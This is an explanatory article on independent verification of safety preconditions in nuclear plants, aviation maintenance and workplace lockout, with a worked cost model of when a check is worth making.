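# Independent confirmation of safety preconditions: how safety-critical industries check before acting, and whether autonomous systems can check for themselves

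## What a safety precondition is, and why someone else confirms it

Independent confirmation means that a second person, device or organisation checks that a condition holds before somebody takes an action that would be dangerous without it. In a nuclear plant, one operator opens a valve and another confirms that it is open before the plant relies on it. In US airline maintenance, the mechanic who did certain safety-critical work may not also inspect it. The practice exists because people make mistakes and are poor at seeing their own. Engineers now face the same problem with robots, driverless vehicles and software agents, which act on their own estimate of whether the conditions for an action hold.

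### The valves at Three Mile Island

Much of the nuclear industry's version of the practice goes back to the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that normally sent water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Because the steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, the plant had a second set of pumps, the auxiliary or emergency feedwater system. These started automatically, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept any water from reaching the steam generators. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator in the control room noted that the emergency pumps were running, which naturally suggested that water was on its way. The plant's licence forbade operation with those valves closed.

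Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody ever established why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes passed before the operators noticed and opened the valves. A test of the emergency pumps two days earlier had required staff to close them, and probably nobody reopened them afterwards, though investigators never settled the point.

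The presidential inquiry into the accident concluded that the eight-minute delay had no significant effect on the outcome, although it added to the operators' confusion. The reactor core was damaged mainly because a different valve, a relief valve, stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours, while the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply. *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent to every licensed plant, nonetheless lists the feedwater valves as perhaps the most notorious case of a staff error that made an event worse. The inquiry's judgement looks sounder on the physical outcome, but the valves are still a very good example of a missing check.

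They did produce a rule. After the accident the regulator drew up an action plan for all US power reactors and published the detailed requirements in November 1980 as a document numbered NUREG-0737. Item I.C.6 told the companies that ran the plants to review their procedures, and to revise them where necessary, so that they had an effective system for verifying that staff had carried out operating activities correctly. Two of its provisions concern a second person:

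- When staff put equipment under control measures, such as hanging tags that forbid anyone to operate it, a second qualified person should verify that they have done so correctly, except where the check would mean significant exposure to radiation.
- When equipment important to safety returns to service, a second qualified operator should verify that the system is correctly aligned, meaning that every valve and switch is in the position the system needs.

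The rule requires a second operator at return to service unless staff run a functional test instead. The test must not compromise the plant's safety, and it must prove that all the equipment, valves and switches involved are correctly aligned. At Three Mile Island, the rule would have required either a second operator to look at the valves after the test of the emergency pumps or a test that pushed water down the whole line.

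The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task I.C*, its record of this part of the action plan, confirms that the agency issued the requirements and set up a tracking item for their implementation. For two neighbouring items in the plan, analysts estimated the reduction in core-melt frequency from better procedures, but the entry for I.C.6 has no such figure. In a 1984 notice to the plants, the regulator argued qualitatively that "even the best operators will make an occasional error" and that a second check is necessary where the consequences are extreme. Some in the industry had complained that the checks took too long and showed a lack of confidence in operators, a concern the regulator dismissed as shortsighted.

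### Preconditions, and the case of two pumps

A safety precondition is a condition that must be true before an action starts for the action to be safe. Nuclear staff call these conditions "prerequisites and initial conditions." When inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission observe a test at a plant, they first verify that these conditions hold, either from records such as a list of valve positions or by looking directly at the instruments and valves.

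The Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for the contractors who run the US government's own nuclear and research sites, gives the example of a safety system with two pumps that discharge into a shared pipe. Either pump can do the job if the other is unavailable. Before anyone isolates pump A for maintenance, someone must confirm that pump B is lined up to run, with its valves open, its power on, and nothing left shut from an earlier job. Pump B's readiness is the safety precondition. The performer is whoever carries out the action or sets up the condition, here the operator who lines up pump B and then isolates pump A. The verifier is whoever checks that the condition holds. If pump B is also isolated when pump A comes out of service, the plant loses the whole safety function, and it may have no sign of the loss because a standby pump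 does nothing visible until an emergency.

A similar event occurred at the Turkey Point plant in Florida in April 1983, more than two years after item I.C.6, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The plant had three steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps. Pump A was out for maintenance, so pumps B and C had to be operable to support Unit 3, which was running at full power. Workers were meanwhile installing new, redundant steam lines to the pumps. An operator received two tags, with instructions to verify that the valves in the new lines were shut and to hang the tags on them. The operator verified the wrong valves. The tags ended up on the older lines, which supplied pumps B and C, and the valves there were closed, leaving all three pumps out of action. Five days later the same operator realised the mistake and reported it. Across the industry, staff errors of this kind continued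 at what the regulator called "an excessive rate" from 1982 through the first part of 1984.

A precondition check differs from a check made after the action. The plant needs to test pump A after the repair to learn whether the repair worked, but that test doesn't show whether pump B was available in the meantime. If someone checks pump B only after pump A has been taken out and finds it unavailable, the plant can only shorten a period without protection that has already begun. Some actions can cause harm immediately, which leaves no such period to shorten. The Department of Energy gives the example of a jumper, a temporary electrical connection, which can shut down critical equipment or set off a safety system as soon as someone fits it in the wrong place. For jumpers, the department advises verifying before and during the work.

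Many checks come after one action and before another, so labeling a check "before" or "after" can mislead. For example, a second operator inspects pump B's valves after a colleague has positioned them and before anyone takes pump A out of service. The inspection is a precondition check because the plant can still decide to keep pump A in service.

A check also needs a criterion against which the verifier can compare the valve or reading. At Arkansas Nuclear One, three consecutive quarterly tests of a station battery in 1982 and 1983 gave values outside the permitted limits, and nobody corrected them. The procedures listed the limits but did not identify them as acceptance criteria, and were vague about what the tester should do if a value fell outside them. Staff measured the battery each time without effectively checking whether it was acceptable.

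### What has to be independent

The Department of Energy recommends a second check because any operator, however proficient, can make a mistake, but two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. A second operator who checks for himself will therefore probably catch the first one's error.

The argument for a second check holds only so far as that check is independent of the first. Suppose the performer misreads the label on one of pump B's valves and opens the wrong one. A verifier who arrives an hour later and reads the labels afresh would miss the error only by misreading the label in the same way. A verifier who watched the performer throughout provides less protection because, as the guide points out, it is natural to assume that a colleague has done the job properly. If the label itself is wrong, both people can read it correctly and still go to the wrong valve, so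 the second check doesn't catch the error. Dependence is the degree to which a failure by the performer makes a failure by the verifier more likely, and any estimate of the second check's value has to allow for it.

Four different things can be independent, and a check can have one of them without the others.

The most obvious way to make a check independent is to have a different person do it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for two appropriately qualified individuals, working independently, who each sign or initial for their own part. Inspectors found plants whose definitions of "independent verification" and "qualified personnel" needed improvement. A second person protects well against slips, such as skipping a step or turning a handle on the neighbouring system, because they have no particular reason to repeat the first person's slip.

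Evidence can be independent too. At Three Mile Island, the running pumps were evidence about the pumps but not about the valves downstream, so a second operator who glanced at the same pump indications would have drawn the same conclusion. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, staff reassembled a valve incorrectly, so that it could perform neither of its two safety functions, and the plant operated in that state from May 1980 to February 1982. The periodic tests of the valve were inadequate and did not show the fault. Having more people repeat those tests would not have helped, but a different kind of evidence would have. The Department of Energy gives the example of a test that runs a system at full flow, which can prove that the valves are correctly set without relying on how the operator set them. A test that only circulates water around the pump proves much less, since the valves on the main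 path could still be closed.

The information the verifier starts from also matters. This is why the guide favors separating the two people by time and distance, so that the verifier has not watched the work or formed an opinion of it. The verifier can still pick up an opinion from written records. At the Rancho Seco plant in California in February 1982, operators filled in log entries on two pieces of equipment without making sure that they were accurate. The plant ran for 29 hours with one of its two diesel generators inoperable, and later for 66 hours with one of its two high-pressure injection pumps inoperable, without anyone in the control room knowing. A verifier who relied on that log would have started with wrong information.

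The guide is a little inconsistent on this point, with stricter checks for starting a reactor than for tagged equipment. For tagged equipment, the verifier is to identify each component from the same procedures, drawings and labels that the performer used. This catches a misreading of a drawing but not a mistake in it. In at least two reactor start-ups, staff had miscalculated the control-rod position at which the reactor would become critical (begin to sustain its chain reaction), and nobody noticed until the start-up was in progress. The department responded by requiring two independent calculations. Where a computer code does the arithmetic, the department also required two independent determinations of the inputs, because running the same code twice on the same inputs would only reproduce the same answer.

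The last is organisation. Two operators on one shift share a supervisor, a schedule, a training course and very likely some local habits. If all the operators believe that a certain valve never needs checking, replacing one with another changes little. The action plan that produced item I.C.6 also provided for an Independent Safety Engineering Group, which is meant to review plant operations independently under Nuclear Regulatory Commission review criteria. Its members can ask whether the procedure is right, which is not part of the job of a verifier working from a checklist.

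### From self-check to independent assessment

The available methods form a rough ladder, with more distance at each step between the performer and the judgement that the condition holds. In the case of the two pumps they look like this:

- Self-check: the operator who lined up pump B goes back over the work before isolating pump A.
- Concurrent dual verification: the verifier identifies pump B's valves separately, agrees with the operator on what to do, and then watches the operator do it.
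- Independent verification: a separate qualified person, uninfluenced by the operator, confirms that the position of each valve and switch on pump B meets the written criteria.
- Interlock: a device or program blocks the isolation of pump A until a sensor shows that pump B is available.
- Independent assessment: a separate person, department or organisation judges whether the design of the pump system, or the evidence for its safety, is adequate.

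The ladder is rough because a higher step cannot always replace a lower one. An interlock avoids errors caused by fatigue or deference to a senior colleague, but it depends on its sensor. The Department of Energy warns that failures in sensors, signal lines and displays have made valve-position lights show the wrong position, in some cases for a long time before anyone noticed. An independent assessment may find a design flaw that no operator could have seen, but the crew cannot use it to check how pump B's valves are set this morning.

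The Department of Energy now lists the 1993 guide as archived, but the department's order *Conduct of Operations* (2026) keeps its central definition of independent verification as a check by a separate qualified person that an operation or a component position conforms to established criteria. Operators of the department's nuclear facilities must choose and specify which equipment, operations and situations require this check. The order treats concurrent dual verification more like an exception, and operators must specify the situations, "if any", in which they allow it.

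## Deciding which conditions need an independent check

The Department of Energy's 2026 order gives operators no criteria for choosing what needs independent verification. It cites a 2019 implementation handbook but doesn't make it binding. The archived 1993 guide has fairly detailed criteria, and aviation regulators use a shorter test. Both industries choose what to check mainly by the harm an error could do. Neither calculates whether a particular check is worth the effort, although the calculation is simple.

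### Equipment and occasions in nuclear facilities

The Department of Energy's guide separates two decisions: which equipment matters enough to check, and on which occasions someone should check it. Equipment qualifies if it serves a function in one of three categories:

- Nuclear safety. Examples are radiation monitors, drain valves that prevent an accidental release, and systems that inject water in an emergency.
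- Environment, safety and health. Examples are fire-fighting water supplies, fume hoods for toxic gases and emergency generators.
- The facility's mission. This covers production equipment whose failure would cause an unplanned shutdown, even if nobody would be hurt.

Facilities should sort their equipment using safety analysis and the effect of leaving each component in the wrong position. Even an ordinary circuit breaker can need an independent check, because it performs a safety function while workers rely on it to keep a circuit dead. Equipment outside all three categories can also need one if testing it might accidentally trigger a safety system.

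The general test for an occasion is whether there is a reasonable chance that something has upset the equipment's function. Staff may have moved its valves, or they may have worked on a similar system nearby and touched the wrong one. The guide names four situations:

- Removing equipment from service. Someone confirms that the remaining equipment can take over, as with pump B, and that the locks and tags protecting the workers are in place.
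- Placing equipment in service. Maintenance staff may have moved valves inside the tagged-off area, and testers may have left a switch in its test position. When several start-up procedures overlap, nobody may be sure of the final position.
- Periodic checks during operation. A routine test of a fire system or a toxic-gas alarm counts as independent because it is separate from the work that set the system up. If the tester changes a component's position, the test no longer counts.
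- Temporary modifications. Jumpers and bypasses need a check when an error could shut down critical equipment, trigger or disable a safety system, or start a machine that could injure someone.

An operations supervisor can exempt a component from an independent check if its position makes no difference, if a reliable indicator or alarm would immediately alert an operator to the error, or if checking it would significantly expose the verifier to radiation or hazardous material. An air vent on a heat exchanger may meet the first condition, because the cooling system may work perfectly well with the vent left open.

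The guide specifically states that position lights on the control panel do not qualify a valve for the exemption for immediate knowledge. The lights can be wrong when a sensor or its wiring fails, and operators can overlook even correct lights, as they did at Three Mile Island. Unlike an alarm, a light only helps an operator who looks at it. Staff may still use the lights as evidence of a valve's position, together with other readings such as flow or pressure.

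When the exposure exemption applies, the facility still needs to know the valve's position. It should confirm the position another way, such as with a reliable remote indicator, accepting weaker evidence to spare the verifier the exposure.

### Maintenance tasks in aviation

US airlines choose which maintenance work needs an independent inspection based on the consequences of an error. The eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* (1964), the part of the federal regulations on airline maintenance, requires each airline's manual to list this work. The list must include at least all work that could cause a failure, malfunction or defect endangering the aircraft if done improperly or with the wrong parts or materials. The requirement doesn't depend on how often mechanics get the job wrong or whether a cockpit warning would reveal the error.

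The same regulations have a rule for twin-engined aircraft that fly long routes far from an airport. An airline may not normally work on both of a matching pair of important systems, such as the two engines, in one maintenance visit, because a mechanic could repeat a mistake and disable both. If the airline can't avoid this, either a different technician must do each job or a second qualified person must directly supervise the one who does both. A qualified person must then test the work on the ground, and also in flight if the airline's programme requires it. A list of individual tasks that need checking could miss this risk, because it comes from combining the two jobs.

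European law uses the term "critical maintenance task". The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014) defines this as assembling or disturbing any system or part in a way that "could directly endanger the flight safety" if an error occurred. After any such task, the maintenance organisation must use an error-capturing method, a procedure for finding mistakes in the work. The CAA's *AMC2 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's text of the European guidance, lists the tasks that organisations should review for their effect on flight safety:

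- tasks that may affect control of the aircraft's path and attitude, such as installing or adjusting flight controls;
- work on systems that keep the aircraft stable, such as the autopilot and fuel transfer;
- tasks that may affect thrust, including installing engines, propellers and rotors;
- overhaul, calibration or adjustment of engines, propellers, transmissions and gearboxes.

The list is only a starting point for the review. Organisations can also use accident reports, audits, flight data and training feedback to identify tasks that keep going wrong and add them to the list.

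The definition dates from a 2015 amendment. *Critical Maintenance Tasks*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, attributes it partly to three safety recommendations. One followed a 2005 accident at Bergen, when bolts fell out of an airliner's elevator (the control surface that pitches the nose up or down) because nobody had tightened the nuts to the required torque. Another followed a fatal light aircraft crash in which a defect in a recently refitted ignition unit affected both ignition systems. Both jobs clearly fall within the list. The third case, in which maintenance staff left two access panels off the wing flap of a Boeing 757, fits less clearly. The regulation covers that sort of mistake separately by requiring someone to verify, after all maintenance, critical or not, that no tools remain in the aircraft and that every removed panel is back on.

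European rules are more flexible than US rules about how to check. The CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* describes independent inspection as one possible error-capturing method. A qualified person may reinspect their own work only when unforeseen circumstances leave no other qualified person available. An organisation that never assigned a second person to the shift can't use this exception.

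### When a check is worth its cost

These rules identify where an error would matter. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses when a check is worth making, for software agents that act on stored information. Suppose an agent has a customer's address from two months ago. It can reasonably post routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, but the loss from an error would be greater in the second.

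The same reasoning applies to pump B. The model needs five quantities:

- p, the probability that the condition is false (pump B is not available);
- r, the verifier's reliability, meaning the probability of a correct answer whether the condition is true or false;
- c, the cost of the check;
- k, the cost of declining (keeping pump A in service and postponing its maintenance);
- L, the loss from acting when the condition is false.

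All the costs are in the same unit, and acting on a true condition costs nothing. The average cost of each choice is then:

- Proceed without checking: pL
- Decline without checking: k
- Check, then act only if the verifier confirms: c + bk + p(1 − r)L

Here b = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) is the probability that the verifier reports the condition false. The last term in the cost of checking accounts for false passes, in which the verifier confirms a condition that is false.

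Take p = 0.02, r = 0.95, c = 1 and k = 10. These values are purely illustrative. Out of 1,000 occasions, the condition is false on 20. The verifier catches 19 of these and passes one. On the other 980 the condition is true, and the verifier confirms 931 and wrongly blocks 49. The verifier therefore stops the action 68 times in 1,000, so b = 0.068, and the average cost of checking is

1 + (0.068 × 10) + 0.001L = 1.68 + 0.001L.

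The expected loss is 0.02L from proceeding, 1.68 + 0.001L from checking, and 10 from declining. Checking has a lower expected loss than proceeding when 0.019L is more than 1.68, and a lower expected loss than declining when 0.001L is less than 8.32. Proceeding is therefore the best choice when L is below about 88, checking when L is between about 88 and 8,320, and declining when L is above 8,320.

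| Loss L | Proceed | Check, then follow the answer | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.73 | 10 | Proceed |
| 500 | 10 | 2.18 | 10 | Check |
| 5,000 | 100 | 6.68 | 10 | Check |
| 10,000 | 200 | 11.68 | 10 | Decline |

Wang and colleagues prove that this order holds generally for a single check of this kind, although the middle range disappears if the check costs too much. In this example, a check is most useful at L = 500, where proceeding and declining both cost 10. It saves 8.82 there before subtracting its own cost, so a check that costs more than 8.82 is never worth making.

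The proof relies on the principle, which Wang and colleagues credit to Ronald Howard's 1966 work, that information has value only if it could change the decision. If the verifier reports that pump B is unavailable, the probability that it is right is only 19/68, or about 0.28, because most such reports are false blocks. With L = 30, acting anyway would give an expected loss of 8.4, which is less than the loss of 10 from declining. The operator would act whatever the verifier reported, so the check has no value. This remains true for L up to about 36. For L between 36 and 88, a report that the pump is unavailable would change the decision, but the expected benefit would be too small to justify the check.

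### Why an imperfect check has a ceiling

At very high stakes, by contrast, even a confirmation can't justify the action. When the verifier confirms that pump B is available, it is wrong once in every 932 confirmations, a probability of about 0.00107. Multiplied by a loss of 10,000, that gives an expected loss of 10.7, which is more than the loss from declining. The operator should decline after either answer, so there is no reason to run the check. Any verifier that is less than 100 per cent reliable leaves some risk after a confirmation, and a large enough loss will make that risk unacceptable.

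A perfect verifier would eliminate this risk. Checking would then be better than declining, no matter how large the loss, as long as the check cost less than (1 − p)k, which is 9.8 here.

Raising the inspector's reliability from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the ceiling from 8,320 to about 43,500. Keeping reliability at 0.95 but making the performer ten times less likely to leave the condition false lifts it to about 84,800. In this example, more careful work by the performer raises the ceiling more than a better inspector does. It also makes checks less necessary at low stakes, because the point at which checking becomes worthwhile rises from 88 to about 800.

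If one unit is ten minutes of an inspector's time, the ceiling of 8,320 units in the original example is about eight weeks of continuous work, far less than the loss of an airliner. Taken literally, the example implies that most aircraft should be grounded after safety-critical maintenance. Presumably airlines can fly because the real numbers are more favourable: mechanics leave far fewer than 2 per cent of critical tasks wrong, cancelling a flight costs much more than ten short inspections, and many errors don't lead to a crash. The example still shows that one inspection isn't enough when the maintenance it checks is poor.

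The nuclear criteria fit this model quite well, although the Department of Energy attaches no numbers to them. The equipment categories cover cases where the loss would be large, and the four situations are mostly times when the condition is more likely to be false. If an air vent's position makes no difference, the loss from getting it wrong is near zero. Aviation's rules are based mainly on the loss. That is defensible when the loss is a crash, because even a rare error is then worth checking for, but the rules are little help to an airline deciding whether to inspect anything beyond the minimum.

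### The cost of checking too much

The Department of Energy warns that some errors don't matter enough to justify the effort of an independent check. Checks can also delay safe work. In the example, 49 of the verifier's 68 adverse reports are false blocks, so nearly three-quarters of the stopped jobs were safe to do. Wang and colleagues make the same point about software safeguards, which leave people's legitimate requests unserved when they decline too often.

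Maintenance companies complained about the burden of checking when Europe drafted its rule on critical tasks, and several commenters argued that the proposal ignored its impact on them. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, rejected this argument, saying that most of the proposal restated existing duties. That answers the complaint about new costs, but it doesn't show that the existing checks were worth what they cost.

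The cost of a check should also include the verifier's exposure to hazards. Suppose pump B is in a high-radiation room, and the dose raises the cost of a visit from 1 to 9. This exceeds the limit of 8.82, so a visit isn't worthwhile however large the possible loss. A remote indicator that costs 1 to read and is right only 80 per cent of the time would still be worth using for losses between about 195 and 1,720. Within that range, this supports the nuclear practice of replacing the visit with a remote reading. Above 1,720, it is better to leave pump A in service.

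The model also treats reliability as fixed, but a verifier with fifty checks to do may give each one less attention than a verifier with five. There is some evidence that routine checks become less reliable in this way. If a tired verifier still confirms 95 per cent of true conditions but catches only half of the false ones, the range of losses for which checking is the best choice shrinks to between 159 and 841. Adding trivial items to the list can therefore weaken the most important checks, even though each item seemed harmless on its own.

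## Carrying out the check in nuclear plants and aircraft maintenance

When a nuclear plant or airline decides that a condition needs an independent check, the checker has to avoid being influenced by the opinion of the person who did the work and avoid disturbing the thing being checked. Nuclear guidance deals mainly with technique, down to which way to turn a valve, while aviation rules deal more with who may inspect and who signs.

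### Checking a valve

Suppose an operator has opened the discharge valve on pump B, and a second person must confirm this before pump A comes out of service. Put in order, the advice in the Department of Energy's 1993 guide comes to five steps:

1. The verifier stays away while the operator works, and goes to the valve later.
2. The verifier identifies the valve afresh, by reading the procedure and then the label on the valve, without relying on the operator to point it out.
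3. The verifier tries to turn the valve towards closed. A closed valve won't move. An open one will, and a slight movement is enough. The verifier then puts it back where it was.
4. The verifier looks for a second indication, such as marks on the valve stem, flow or pressure.
5. If anything disagrees with the procedure, the verifier stops and tells the supervisor, leaving the valve alone.

In the third step, the verifier must never test a closed valve by opening it, because opening it even slightly can pressurise the downstream pipe or release hazardous material into it. The verifier can turn an open valve slightly towards closed, since this has almost no effect on the flow.

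The turning test shows only whether a valve can move towards closed, which isn't quite what the procedure requires people to check. The table shows how each indication would respond to four possible valve states.

| True state of the valve | Turning it towards closed | Looking at marks on the stem | Reading the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Moves | Open | Normal |
| Half open | Moves | Partly open | Possibly normal |
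| Closed | Doesn't move | Closed | None, unless water arrives by another route |
| Seized open | Doesn't move | Open | Normal |

If pump B's discharge valve is half open when it should be fully open, it passes the turning test and may also pass the flow test. If a valve that isolates pump A has seized open when it should be closed, it resists turning just as a closed valve would. Accurate marks on the stem would reveal both errors, but the guide warns that a mechanical indicator may no longer match the valve's position after maintenance or even normal use, and that the height of an unmarked stem is not reliable evidence. According to the guide, a physical test is therefore preferable, confirmed by a visual check and by instrument readings where possible.

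Instrument readings have a similar weakness. If a circuit has more than one supply, voltage on it does not prove that a particular breaker is closed. The guide advises against relying on such readings alone unless the facility has specified where and when that is acceptable.

No one, including the verifier, may operate a component that has a danger tag, so the verifier cannot use the turning test on the valves that protect the people working on pump A. Instead, the verifier confirms that the tag is on the right component, compares the position written on the tag with the position required by the procedure, and looks for other evidence such as flow or pressure. This check depends on the performer more than the turning test does, because the performer normally fills in the tag.

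Under the fifth step, a verifier who finds a valve unexpectedly shut does not open it, because the verifier may be reading the wrong line of the procedure or standing at the wrong valve. A verifier who moved the valve would also become its performer, and nobody would have checked its final position. The supervisor resolves the disagreement, for example by testing the valve in person, and must approve any change.

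The department recommends specific training, even for experienced operators, in verification techniques and in avoiding undue influence as either performer or verifier. The briefing before a job should settle who will verify and how.

### When the verifier has to watch

A verifier can check the work afterward when the finished state of the equipment shows whether the work was done correctly. When it doesn't, the guide recommends concurrent dual verification, in which the verifier is present during the work.

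A throttled valve, one set partway between open and closed, is a good example. Operators usually set it by closing it fully and then opening it a specified number of turns. Suppose the procedure calls for four turns and the operator miscounts and stops at three. A verifier who later repeats the procedure will leave the valve at four turns but erase the setting that needed checking. Only the verifier has set the new position, so a miscount by the verifier would go unnoticed. Counting the turns while closing the valve would reveal the operator's error, but the verifier would still have to reopen it, and the new setting would be unchecked.

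The guide first suggests marking the valve stem so that a verifier can later see the setting without touching the valve. If someone has to close and reopen the valve to establish its position, the operator and the verifier should both be present. The verifier confirms that they have the right valve, that the operator has read the required position correctly, and that the operator sets it correctly. Any available flow or pressure readings provide a further check.

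Temporary jumpers need the same method because a misplaced one can cause damage before anyone checks it afterward. The two people therefore have to agree on the terminals before the performer touches them.

Work that must be done in sequence is another case. Some bolted covers will be damaged unless the mechanic tightens the bolts in a set order to a set torque. A verifier who sees only the finished cover can't tell what order the mechanic followed.

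Concurrent verification reduces independence in all these cases. Separate identification restores part of it, provided each person finds the component independently before they compare answers. If the performer walks up to a terminal and asks "this one?", the verifier has little to do except agree. The guide says facilities should have the two interact as little as possible.

### The current requirement at Department of Energy sites

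The techniques in the guide are advice, but the order *Conduct of Operations*, which the Department of Energy approved as Order 422.1A on 5 August 2026, is binding. It replaced a 2010 order, which had replaced the order that the 1993 guide was written to support. It applies to the department's nuclear facilities in Hazard Categories 1, 2 and 3, and programme offices decide whether to extend it to others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not the department, regulates commercial power reactors.

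The order requires operators to establish practices for verifying that critical equipment is set up as the controlling documents specify. Operators must decide what needs independent verification and when, and set out methods for performing and documenting it. If they use concurrent dual verification, they must also set out methods for that.

The heading above these requirements misprints "Independent Verification" as "Interdependent Verification", but the text below it uses "independent".

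The order requires a method but doesn't specify one. It has no rules about separation in time, turning a valve towards closed or reporting a discrepancy without correcting it. A facility could write a procedure in which the verifier follows the operator from valve to valve, call it independent verification, and have evidence of meeting each of the order's requirements. The value of the check would then depend on local management and outside assessors. A Department of Energy handbook for assessors (2014) includes the criterion that verification of equipment alignment and of the absence of energy is "truly performed independently".

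The change may also take time to reach the sites. Private contractors run most of the department's facilities. Cancelling the old order doesn't alter their contracts, so requirements already in a contract stay in force until the department and the contractor change it.

### Inspecting an aircraft after maintenance

For US airlines, the main rule on inspectors is section 121.371 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Required inspection personnel*. Nobody may perform a required inspection of work they did themselves. The inspector must hold the appropriate certificate and have the training, qualifications and authorisation for the job.

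The inspector must also be under the supervision and control of an inspection unit "at that time", meaning during the inspection. This wording seems to allow a mechanic from the maintenance floor to inspect a colleague's work, as long as the mechanic answers to the inspection unit while doing so. The supervisor who needs the aircraft back in service then does not direct the inspection.

Airlines must keep a current list of authorised inspectors, showing each inspector's name, occupational title and permitted inspections. They must also give each inspector written information about their responsibilities, authority and limits. These records make it possible to check afterwards whether the person who signed was authorised to do so. However, the section does not require the inspection to be separated in time from the work, so an inspector who had watched the entire job could still comply with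 it.

The European system divides the signatures differently. The CAA's *Performance of maintenance*, the UK edition of the European guidance on independent inspection, describes two roles. The "authorised person" performs or supervises the task and takes full responsibility for its completion. The "independent qualified person" inspects the work and attests that it is satisfactory and that they found no deficiencies.

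The authorised person then signs off the task or issues the certificate of release to service, which allows the aircraft to fly again. The inspector doesn't sign this certificate and needs no authority to do so. The inspector can hold up a release by refusing to attest to the work, but can't release the aircraft. The work card should identify both people and record the details of the inspection before the authorised person signs.

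The guidance is most specific about control systems. An independent inspection should establish correct assembly, correct locking and correct "sense of operation", meaning that each control moves the aircraft in the intended direction. After maintenance on a control system, the inspector should independently consider six points:

- whether every part that someone disconnected or disturbed is correctly assembled and locked;
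- whether the whole system moves fully and freely over its complete range;
- whether the cables have the correct tension, with adequate clearance at the secondary stops;
- whether the controls operate in the correct sense;
- whether interconnected control systems interact correctly through their full range;
- whether any software involved in the task is right, including its version and its compatibility with the aircraft.

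Checking only the first point would miss some dangerous errors. If a mechanic crosses the two cables to the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, every joint may still be tight and properly locked, but the aircraft would roll right when the pilot turned the control left. An inspector who moves the control and watches the surface will see this immediately, without working out how the mechanic routed the cables. Like a full-flow test of a pump, this test provides evidence about the function as well as the parts.

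An inspector also needs to know what a correct installation looks like. The CAA suggests using people authorised to sign off the same task, or a similar task on a similar product if they have had practical training in the task they will inspect. An aircraft's commander can also inspect if they have a limited certification authorisation, adequate training and enough experience.

A parallel CAA text, also titled *Performance of maintenance*, covers work under the UK's continuing-airworthiness rules that is done outside the kind of approved organisation those rules describe. The independent inspector may be a licensed engineer or a pilot licensed for the aircraft type, and the authorised person doing the job must assess whether the inspector is suitable. The authorised person is not allowed to finish the job and then show the inspector how to inspect it. An inspector taught this way would look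 for what the authorised person thought important and would probably share any misunderstanding. The authorised person still judges who is competent to check their work, which is a weaker arrangement than an inspection unit with its own list.

### When no second person is available

A helicopter can break down at a remote site with a pilot and one mechanic present. For smaller commercial operators, section 135.429, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Required inspection personnel* for commuter and charter flying, has the same ban on inspecting one's own work. It makes one exception to the usual requirements for inspectors. For rotorcraft operating in remote areas or sites, the US aviation regulator may approve procedures that let a pilot perform a required inspection when no other qualified person is available. Five conditions apply:

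1. The operator employs the pilot.
2. The operator satisfies the regulator that each pilot it authorises has the proper training and qualifications.
3. The inspection results from a mechanical interruption and is not part of the operator's continuous maintenance programme.
4. Someone inspects the item after every flight until a certificated mechanic, other than the one who did the original work, has inspected it.
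5. If the item is part of the flight control system, the operator flight-tests and reinspects it before approving the aircraft's return to service.

This exception relaxes the qualifications required of the inspector but still requires a second person. The same section bans self-inspection, and nothing in the exception lets pilots inspect their own repairs. A pilot who repairs a helicopter alone would apparently still have to wait for someone else to inspect it.

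The European provision goes further by allowing a "reinspection", in which the authorised person who did the work also inspects it as the independent qualified person. The CAA allows this only when a second person is unexpectedly unavailable. Otherwise, the same conditions apply as for an independent inspection, so on a control system the person would go through the same six points. The work card should record the details of the reinspection and who did it, and the aircraft can be released only after a satisfactory result.

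The two exceptions protect against different mistakes. A mechanic who forgot to lock a nut may well notice on a second pass, especially with a list. But if the mechanic misread the manual and believes the nut needs no lock, the second pass will probably confirm the error. A pilot with less mechanical knowledge might at least ask why the nut looks different from the one on the other side. The US exception also requires repeated inspections until another mechanic has seen the work, while the European text on reinspection does not require anyone else to check it later. The US exception therefore seems safer, but it covers only helicopters in remote places, and other operators cannot legally release the aircraft until an inspector arrives.

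### Lockout, where the worker does the checking

Before someone reaches into a machine to repair it, the machine must be cut off from its energy and unable to restart. Workers do this through lockout, which means putting a lock on the breaker, valve or other device that isolates the energy. Where a lock won't fit, they use a warning tag. Ordinary US workplaces normally rely on a self-check to confirm that the machine is isolated, although a mistake can be very dangerous.

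*The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (29 CFR 1910.147), a rule from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, sets a fixed order: prepare, shut the machine down, isolate it, apply the locks or tags, and release any stored energy, such as pressure or a raised weight. The "authorized employee" must then verify the isolation before starting work. If stored energy could build up again to a hazardous level, verification must continue until the work is finished or the danger has passed.

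Under the federal lockout rule, an authorised employee is someone who locks out a machine in order to service it, and only the employees doing the servicing may apply the lockout. The same person may therefore isolate the machine, confirm the isolation and climb inside. A second person may verify the isolation, but the federal rule doesn't require it. Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, counts anyone who verifies energy isolation as an authorised employee.

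The independent check in the federal rule is an inspection of each lockout procedure, done at least once a year by an authorised employee who isn't one of those using it. The inspector checks that people are following both the procedure and the rule. Where the site uses locks, the inspector also reviews each authorised employee's responsibilities with that employee. The employer must certify the inspection, recording the machine, the date, the employees involved and the inspector's identity. An annual inspection can reveal that a procedure omits a second power supply, but not whether somebody opened the right breaker on a given day.

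The Department of Energy's guide, by contrast, calls for independent verification "always" after someone installs a lockout or tagout. Under the workplace rule, the mechanic who locked out pump A confirms the isolation and starts work, but under the guide a separate person first confirms that the tags are on the right components and that the protection is adequate.

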